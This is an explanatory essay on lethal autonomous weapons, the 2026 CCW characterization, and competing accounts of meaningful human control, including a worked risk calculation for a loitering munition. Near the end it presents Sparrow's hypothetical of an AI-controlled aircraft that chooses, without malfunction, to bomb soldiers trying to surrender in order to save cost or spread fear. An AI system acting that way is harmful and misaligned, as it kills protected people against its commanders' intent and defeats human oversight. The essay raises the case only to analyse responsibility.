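# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons, and the risk of placing offensive weapons under a single AI system

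## What is a lethal autonomous weapon?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human acting at those steps. To "engage" a target means to use force against it, whether by firing, detonating or diving onto it. People still build the weapon, describe what it should attack and switch it on, but they do not choose the particular tank, radar or person it strikes, or the moment of the strike. Crude versions have long existed, including landmines and the guns that warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down missiles automatically. Better sensors and machine learning have since enabled such weapons to recognise more kinds of things, so armed forces might want to use them in more places.

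Most diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners and many governments have asked for "meaningful human control", roughly meaning that people should keep enough knowledge, time and power to make the real decisions about a weapon's use of force. A less familiar worry is that an armed force could give command of a large share of its offensive weapons to one AI system, or to many copies of one model.

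### The steps of an attack

In an attack on an enemy air-defence radar, a sensor first finds something, such as a radio emission from a hillside. Someone then has to identify the source as a military radar and not the one at the local airport. Selecting it means choosing it over other possible targets. The decision to attack comes next and includes the legal judgement and the order itself. The force engages the radar, then assesses whether it still works and what else the strike damaged.

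Real doctrine has more stages than this. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), describes NATO's process. In planned operations, political leaders first define which kinds of target the force may consider. Analysts propose candidates, reviewers test the intelligence behind them, and each candidate must then be validated as a lawful target. The crew that will fire must also confirm that the object it is about to attack is the validated target. For targets found too late for this process, the force uses a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Sari concludes that selection is the gradual narrowing of a pool of possible targets and does not happen at any single moment. People do part of the narrowing even for the most autonomous weapon, because they write its target profile, the set of sensor signatures it treats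 as a target.

A human can be in, on or out of this loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. If the operator is confused, busy or asleep, an on-the-loop weapon still fires, while an in-the-loop weapon does not.

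The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The 2012 wording of this definition, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, explicitly included weapons that operators can override, so a supervised weapon can still be autonomous. The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

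### What states agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafts text on LAWS, adopted a "characterization" of these weapons by consensus. Paragraph 25 of the group's report, quoted in Sari's EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" so as to cause loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system.

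Paragraph 25 is not legally binding. In November the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The paragraph is still the closest thing states have to a shared definition.

The most important word in the characterization is "capable". On the day of adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the characterization depends on what a system can do, and that its design purpose and primary function are irrelevant, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals to make them count but did not adopt them. On that reading, a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the category by marketing it for supervised use, and a gun with an automatic mode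 seems to stay in the category even while its crew leaves that mode off.

The chair applied the same logic to killing, so a weapon capable of lethal engagement counts even if a given strike only wrecks equipment. In the debate of 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea had suggested adding lethal force to the opening sentence. Panama had objected that lethality has no basis in the law of armed conflict, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. The adopted sentence mentions loss of life, but the capability reading removes much of the narrowing effect Panama feared.

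A second set of arguments concerned how much a human must choose before a weapon stops being autonomous. If a commander orders a weapon to look for mobile rocket launchers, the commander has chosen a category and the weapon finds the individual launcher. Paragraph 25 does not exclude a system on that ground, but it does exclude one when the people behind the attack have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that those people had identified.

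Bangladesh wanted the words in another order, "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each target in the group. Under the phrase the chair explained, a weapon could apparently choose among the vehicles of one identified column and still fall outside the characterization. Ireland saw a further gap. The chair's understanding settles who must choose, but it doesn't address how long the choice remains valid. An operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. A column that was purely military at dawn may have refugees in it by noon.

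Sari's own criticism in EJIL: Talk! concerns the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which meant that a part belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the system. "Operating together" is a looser requirement. In a modern network, one drone's camera may spot a vehicle, a server elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire, with different machines in those roles an hour later. No one could then say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Sari adds that, since the test is capability, a sensor or a piece of software might count merely because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. It might then need the legal review that states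 must carry out for new weapons.

The chair answered that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids words that delegations understood differently. That is plausible for a missile and its launcher, whose makers design them to fit, but harder to believe for a network whose parts come together by circumstance. Sari does not treat the breadth as a defect in itself. It could be useful for a force that links many weapons to one AI, because a narrower phrase would let the owner present each component as harmless on its own. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and asked states not to reduce its scope, but that was before the wording changed.

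### From ship guns to drones

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the engagement. Few people find it alarming, because it targets missiles and aircraft, operates mostly over empty sea, and has a crew who can intervene. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes such conditions as typical, with operators supervising almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and armed forces using most of them only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Mines are the major exception, and states wrote special treaties about them because of the harm they did.

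Radar-hunting munitions use the same principle to attack. The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. As Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set the confidence required for a match, but the weapon finds the particular radar. If the crew cannot call it off, the human is out of the loop.

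Rafael's SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, relies on a camera. Its software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares that with the seeker's images during the approach. Sari points out that the software uses visible features as a proxy for the legally relevant ones. An emission with the signature of an air-defence radar is strong evidence of military use, but the outline of a truck is much weaker evidence because civilians drive similar trucks.

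Some drones guide themselves only in the last stretch of flight. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle, and the software then keeps the drone on that vehicle so that the attack can continue if the radio link is lost. The ICRC leaves "locking on" to a pre-defined target outside its definition of an autonomous weapon, and the exclusion for specific targets in paragraph 25 supports the same reading. But a small change to the software can move a drone across the boundary. If the drone loses the vehicle behind some trees and its software is allowed to switch to the next similar shape, the weapon has begun to select targets. A test based on capability is also hard to apply in some cases, such as a drone with a search mode that its operator never switches on.

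Descriptions of new products often leave their place on this scale unclear. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) counts the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, among fielded autonomous weapons. The Bullfrog detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them, which leaves open who or what decides to fire. If a marine must approve each shot, the Bullfrog has a human in the loop in that mode, and it would be a LAWS only if it can also fire without that approval.

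Decision-support systems are a separate category. They propose targets or plans and leave the order to attack to a person. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. By definition, as Sari puts it, at least one layer of human decision-making separates the output of such software from any use of force, so the software is not itself a weapon. The amount of human judgment involved varies a great deal. Some tools inform a decision that remains open, while others leave the operator only to confirm a suggestion. An operator who confirms every suggestion is formally in the loop, but the strikes may differ little from those of an autonomous weapon.

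### The law of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its rules on attack come up throughout the debate.

Distinction means that an attacker may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected.

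Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule doesn't specify how to weigh the harm against the advantage, which is one reason few people think current software can apply it.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take beforehand. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least.

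An autonomous weapon strikes some time after the last human act, and the ICRC and Sari disagree about how the law treats that interval. For the ICRC, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the person must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. A person can foresee this only if there are strict limits on the weapon's targets, duration and place of use.

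Sari replies in the Lieber Institute post that the duty to verify applies to an actual object. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still check whether the object a sensor detects is a launcher or an ice-cream van, and that object has not been detected before launch. The machine must therefore do some of the checking, with people answerable for how it performs. Sari argues that if the law required humans to make every such determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion that the ICRC itself does not draw. Sari seems to be right about timing, but the case for the ICRC's limits still holds, because a commander who cannot see the eventual target can at least restrict what it could be.

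States must also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, has stressed that these reviews are a legal obligation, not merely good practice. The Protocol binds only its parties, and Turkey, which is not one, told the GGE that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. A software update can change what a weapon attacks long after its review, so an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets.

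### One weapon alone, and many weapons under one AI

A weapon's autonomy is separate from the number of weapons one AI directs. A minefield is wholly autonomous, but nothing commands it. By contrast, a single program could assign targets to a thousand ordinary missiles that fly to fixed coordinates and cannot search for anything. None of the missiles would be an autonomous weapon, yet one error in the program could misdirect them all. The program is a decision-support system if an officer approves its plan. Without that approval, the program and its missiles together might count as one very large LAWS, at least on Sari's broad reading of "operating together".

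The two problems can occur together. In a drone swarm, each weapon may select its own targets while shared software coordinates the group, and the ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour that a commander cannot reasonably anticipate. But the problems call for different remedies. Limiting each weapon's targets, area and hours of operation does not limit how many weapons one program may command. Splitting command among several independent systems would reduce the number of weapons each one controls, but it would not protect the driver of a civilian truck that matches a badly written target profile.

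## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group named after the treaty rule on weapon reviews. In March of that year a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less clear. A 2011 ministry note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

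A minister could defend both statements at once, because a person would still have set the limits of the aircraft's mission. Article 36 objected that nobody envisages an autonomous weapon without a human setting some of its parameters, so "human control" in that sense excludes nothing. The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and listed three minimum requirements:

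- **Information.** The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and the reason why a specific object has been suggested as a target.
- **Action.** A person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The words "over individual attacks" were essential to the proposal. The group accepted that one attack may cover several objects, but thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each required fresh thought about the target, context and effects.

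Others soon used the phrase without those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase could now refer to control over weapon systems, over their "critical functions" or over individual attacks, and urged users to say which they meant. The choice matters in practice because a crew that can switch off a weapon at any moment controls the system but may know nothing about the attack the weapon is about to make.

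### What people must know and be able to do

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is needed to fire the weapon but doesn't decide anything.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, used the button-presser as one of two premises. The other was that most people would not accept a machine that applies force with no human control at all. Heather Roff is a political scientist and Richard Moyes runs Article 36, and they wrote for diplomats who were about to meet in Geneva. They proposed four elements of control:

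- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Reliability includes failing without catastrophe, and transparency means that users can find out which goals and reasoning lie behind what the system does.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and there is some means of intervening later.
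- People are accountable, including those in the organisations that produce the weapon.

Roff and Moyes accept that some weapons operate faster than people can react, and they allow intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". An automatic cut-off could therefore satisfy their element of intervention.

They are much stricter about the level of command. Humans must exercise control at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the strikes within it. A weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

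Article 36 (2016) derived this rule from the structure of the law. Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. A machine programmed to strike the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle runs a process that a commander has taken into account when judging whether an attack is lawful. The machine itself does not apply the law. The group feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "an attack". If a week-long search of a whole province counted as one attack, a commander could find it lawful on its expected overall results, even though some strikes within it would be violations. Roff and Moyes share this worry but admit that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends. It is still unsettled how close together the targets must be and how long an attack may last.

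Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, took existing practice as their starting point. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were then analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. A bomber pilot may strike a fixed target that other people chose and checked. At least thirty countries have defensive guns or missiles that can fire without a separate human decision for each target. In all these cases, the authors thought, people do exercise control. They identified three components:

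- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre disagreed mainly with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. In 2014 the committee had demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means to abort the attack rapidly. They replied that commanders have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

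The catapult example is a good argument against demanding full awareness, but a weaker one against requiring a way to abort, because a rock lands before much can change, while a loitering munition may search for hours. Article 36 took a middle position in 2016, suggesting that a weapon may need a way to be stopped if it operates over a longer period. The two sides differ little in practice, because Horowitz and Scharre also consider time limits and clear deactivation procedures important design features.

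A deeper disagreement is about what control is for. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools of thought. One treats meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces obey existing law. The other treats it as an additional rule, so that a weapon able to meet every existing legal requirement could still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between them, but their test requires only enough information to ensure lawfulness. Someone who objects to a lawful killing because no person chose the victim would want more than that.

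### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will, adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, the process that led to the action must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help someone in danger recognises the reason to act but cannot respond to it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. The paper treats a weapon, its interface and the people who use it as one decision-making process and sets two conditions for that process.

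**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which they depend. The test is partly hypothetical and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. To pass, the system would have to detect children if they were at the target, detect none if there were none, and change its behaviour if the commander's reasons changed. A system with a good record can still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

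**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present during the strike. A drunk driver may be unable to judge carefully when they crash, but responsibility traces back to their decision to drink before driving.

Control can fail on this account even if nobody means any harm. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will use it sensibly. The commanders accept responsibility for using it sensibly but overestimate what it can do because they were poorly trained. No one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the tracing condition fails. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls such cases responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible, and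 says the purpose of meaningful human control is to avoid them.

On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, can still have meaningful human control over it. The weapon is responding to that commander's reasons, which are bad ones, and the blame is easy to place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result, which may seem odd, because they consider control necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct.

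The theory is less satisfactory on whose reasons count. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's, and choosing among them is, on this account, itself a moral question. Two people could therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

### Limits on targets, area and time

A commander deciding whether to launch a weapon needs a more concrete account of human control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives a practical one. The two organisations had held a workshop in 2019 at which experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

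Because the surroundings, not the user, trigger each strike, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. They group the measures that can achieve this under three headings:

- **Controls on the weapon** restrict its types of target, the area it may search, how long it may operate and the effects it can have. They also include a fail-safe, such as self-destruction if the weapon malfunctions or leaves its area.
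- **Controls on the environment** keep civilians away from the weapon. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs.
- **Controls through human–machine interaction** allow a person to supervise the weapon, veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

The workshop found no combination of controls that suits every case. Most uses need all three kinds, but where one is weak the others can be stricter. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, for example, the user cannot count on a veto and should narrow the list of targets. Boulanin and colleagues think that a weapon aimed at objects could operate without supervision in some narrow circumstances. They doubt this for weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender or a civilian can join the fighting at any moment.

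Article 36 argues that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer operation necessarily mean less control. This doesn't hold across different environments, because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land. Military writers have reached similar criteria. In *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, Cook proposes judging control by time, geography and "discernment".

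The number of attacks gets less attention. Boulanin and colleagues expect a user to know how many munitions the weapon can deliver in an attack. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits on duration, area and "scale of use", the last of which presumably covers the number of strikes.

### A worked example

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to find an enemy air-defence radar somewhere within 20 square kilometres, and lets it search for 2 hours. Civilian objects with a similar signature appear at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour, and the munition mistakes 10% of them for the radar. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the product of the four figures:

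20 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.2

If the crew limits the search to 5 square kilometres and half an hour, the result is 5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0125. The risk falls from about one wrongful attack in 5 missions to one in 80. (A munition that can dive only once cannot make two mistakes, so the true chance for the long search is slightly lower, at about 18%.)

| Plan | Similar civilian objects expected | Wrongful attacks expected |
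|---|---|---|
| One search of 20 km² for 2 hours | 2 | 0.2 |
| One search of 5 km² for half an hour | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 16 short searches covering the same area and time as the long one | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 short searches | 12.5 | 1.25 |

The third row replaces the long search with sixteen short ones under tighter limits. Together they cover the same ground for the same time, and carry the same total risk if nobody learns anything between them. They help because a person can look again before every launch. The commander can leave out the quarter that contains the airport, or stop once the radar is destroyed. That advantage disappears if the crew simply presses "launch" sixteen times. The last row shows why the number of attacks needs its own limit. One order could send out a hundred munitions that all stay within their limits on area and time, and the expected number of wrongful attacks would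 be more than one.

The two single missions get different results under the various accounts. Under Article 36's original criteria, the launch is a positive human act, but the crew will not learn before the strike why the munition picked a particular object. The closest comparison is the group's discussion of sensor-fused weapons, which search a predefined area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and fixed and the time short, the commander should be able to know what else the weapon might hit, such as a tractor or a school bus. The half-hour search fits that description fairly well, but the two-hour search fits it badly because two similar civilian objects are likely to appear after the commander's last look.

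A munition with a single warhead easily complies with Roff and Moyes's ban on moving from one attack to another. Their requirement for timely action is harder to meet, because the information available at launch may no longer be relevant when the munition dives.

Horowitz and Scharre's components depend more on what the commander knows than on the size of the area. A commander who has seen the 10% figure in test results and has a reasonable estimate of the civilian traffic can make an informed decision about either mission. The lack of an abort link would not by itself rule out the longer mission. But if nobody has measured the error rate, even the short search does not qualify as meaningful human control, because the commander cannot tell whether the attack is lawful.

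Under the tracking condition, the 10% figure measures how often the weapon fails to respond to a morally relevant fact. A smaller area doesn't change that figure, but it reduces the number of difficult cases the munition will meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of remedy, and give the example of a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Without a radio link, the munition also fails to track changes in the commander's reasons, such as a ceasefire ten minutes after launch. The tracing condition requires someone who knows about the 10% figure and accepts responsibility for the result.

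In the SIPRI and ICRC report, Boulanin and colleagues say supervision is unnecessary only in the most static and predictable settings, so they would probably require it for the two-hour search. The ICRC (2026) is now stricter and wants a treaty to confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Both missions fail that requirement because the example assumes that civilian objects will appear. The crew would have to find somewhere the rate is practically zero, such as a closed stretch of sea.

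### Is the phrase too vague?

None of these accounts states how much risk is too much. A sixteenfold difference between two missions clearly matters, but "adequate" information, "reasonable certainty" and accountability "to a certain standard" don't show where to draw the line. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that could make the problem seem solved and lead governments into bad policy. Article 36 complained that the British government's promise of human control meant little without an explanation of what it involved, and Article 36 is open to the same complaint.

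Moyes answered this objection in the 2016 paper. Article 36 argued that the word "meaningful" shows where states still have to work out what control they require. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would leave them the same work, as does the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The paper prefers "meaningful" because it is broad and does not vary with context as "appropriate" does. It also suggests that some critics dislike the phrase because states did not invent it, which may be true but does not make the phrase clearer.

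This is a good answer to anyone who wants a different adjective, but it does not help an officer who needs to know whether two hours is too long. A stronger defence is that the law of war already relies on open standards. No number defines "excessive" civilian harm or a "feasible" precaution, yet armed forces apply both rules and lawyers argue about particular cases. Even as it stands, "meaningful human control" rules out a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If the words "over individual attacks" are restored, it also rules out a weapon that proceeds from one attack to the next by itself.

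Roff and Moyes add that the alternative of only requiring compliance with existing law is no more precise. The law regulates "attacks", and autonomous weapons may stretch the meaning of that word. They acknowledge that deciding how much control is enough will be a political choice.

The objection therefore succeeds against a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" without setting specific limits, because a government could sign it and change nothing. It is much weaker against a treaty that also limits the targets, area, time and number of attacks.

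### Does the targeting process already provide control?

Another objection is that these accounts focus too much on the last moments before a strike and too little on the targeting process that leads up to it. Boulanin and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, recognise that control may be spread across people working at different stages of that process. Mark Roorda, whose view Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, goes further. He argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with no operator involved at the moment of attack, provided that commanders have properly followed a targeting procedure such as NATO's. They would then use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and would clearly be responsible if they used it elsewhere.

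This argument has a lot of merit. A bomber pilot who strikes a fixed target relies on other people's work, and few would call the strike uncontrolled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that commanders can do what the procedure assumes. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. This includes its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff can deactivate it at once, the risk that an enemy could tamper with its software, and the training of its operators. An official procedure can require a general to assess all this, but it can't guarantee that the general understands the answers. People who rely heavily on computers may also feel less responsible for the outcome,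 regardless of the rules.

Boulanin and colleagues want safeguards throughout the chain of command, but insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where someone can judge the specific attack. They add that dividing the work among several people may weaken control.

The objection is persuasive for a weapon that flies to a target people have already examined, such as the building that analysts and lawyers reviewed in the bomber's case. For the loitering munition, they approved only a library of signatures. If a civilian radar with a similar signature starts transmitting an hour after launch, nobody in the targeting process will have considered that radar.

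## Why should a human decide to use lethal force?

If the munition in the last example could tell civilian radars from military ones more reliably than any officer, it would be less obvious why a person had to make the decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he answers that it should not, however well it performs. Other opponents of autonomous weapons rely more on the mistakes machines make, and some arguments combine both objections.

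### Does the law require a human judgement?

The legal argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack is lawful only if it meets the rules on proportionality and precautions.
2. Applying these rules takes judgements of value about a particular attack, which no formula can supply.
3. The law places the duty to make these judgements on people.
4. A weapon may therefore attack only if a person has judged that attack.

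The ICRC supports the second premise in detail. Destroying the same kind of object can bring a large advantage one day and almost none the next, depending on how the wider battle is going. The expected harm depends on who is nearby when the strike comes, and it includes indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee. States disagree on whether to assess the advantage strike by strike or for the attack as a whole. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur, adds in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that lawyers interpret the rule through notions such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander".

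Distinction can require the same kind of judgement. Asaro summarises the ICRC's three tests for whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The act must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. A civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell them therefore remains protected, while one who steals them for the enemy does not, even though the two thefts would look the same on camera.

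Asaro goes further and argues that the law requires combatants to deliberate about the lives an attack may take, so even a machine that reached the right answer would not fulfill the duty. A general can delegate authority down to a private because a human is responsible at every level, but nobody can delegate it to something that is not responsible. Asaro compares this with due process in court, which gives people the right to question a rule, and its application to them, in front of other people.

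Part of this case is out of date. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory interpretations of a law. Current AI models can readily set out such interpretations, though that does not make them reliable at judging an attack.

The best reply accepts all three premises and agrees that a person must judge the attack. But the premises don't establish when, and a commander can do it before launch. The ICRC allows for this by treating the attack as starting when the weapon is activated. It cites the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several rules on attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it. If a navy sends a weapon to hunt enemy warships in a closed stretch of sea, the commander can expect almost no civilian harm whichever ship it finds. Heyns also thought that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield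 might comply with the law. He was more doubtful about one that must distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

The reply works as long as the facts don't change between launch and strike. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their status is stable. A bus is a military objective only while it carries troops, and it may carry children later the same day. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The legal argument supports such a limit well. It supports requiring a human decision before every strike only if Asaro's stronger reading is right. Asaro describes that requirement as implicit in the law, which is why he wants a treaty to state it.

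### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a philosophical paper that predates Article 36's of the same name, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks who should face the charge here and argues that nobody fairly can:

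- A just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. We owe our enemies at least that much respect, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
- The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control everything it does.
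- Blaming the commander is also unfair, because the orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
- The machine itself cannot bear blame, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
- Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child acts too independently for the commander to be in control, but understands too little to deserve punishment. A machine could deserve punishment only if it became a moral person, but then its owners should grieve for it as they would for a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. Human approval does not always settle who is to blame. If a pilot fires because an AI display has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

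The argument does not apply to every weapon that selects its own targets. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. A munition that compares radar signals with a fixed library seems similar. The responsibility gap emerges as a system's behaviour depends more on what it has learned and less on what its makers and users intended.

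Even then, the commander may bear more responsibility than Sparrow allows. Military commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns doubts that many commanders would understand a complex weapon well enough for this rule to apply. But launching a weapon without understanding it can itself be unlawful, even if that lack of understanding seems to excuse the commander for the killing. The ICRC considers using a weapon an indiscriminate attack, "tantamount to blind firing", if its users cannot sufficiently predict its effects.

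Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. But wrongful killings can hardly be both typical of a weapon and unforeseeable to its users, who will know the risk after the first few. The remaining gap is between the seriousness of the wrong and the blame anyone bears for it. The officer in Sparrow's example may be guilty only of recklessness for killings that would ordinarily be murder.

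Governments could narrow the gap further by assigning duties. Heyns suggests naming a responsible person before each use, dividing responsibility among those involved, and fitting recorders so that officials can review the footage after every lethal strike. He also suggests relying more on state responsibility, which would avoid the need to find a guilty individual and seems fairer than leaving victims to sue a manufacturer in a foreign court. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. Consent makes the arrangement fairer to that person. A court and the families would have someone to question, even though that person did not do the killing, and a senior officer who has agreed to answer for the machines has good reason to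 ask for better tests.

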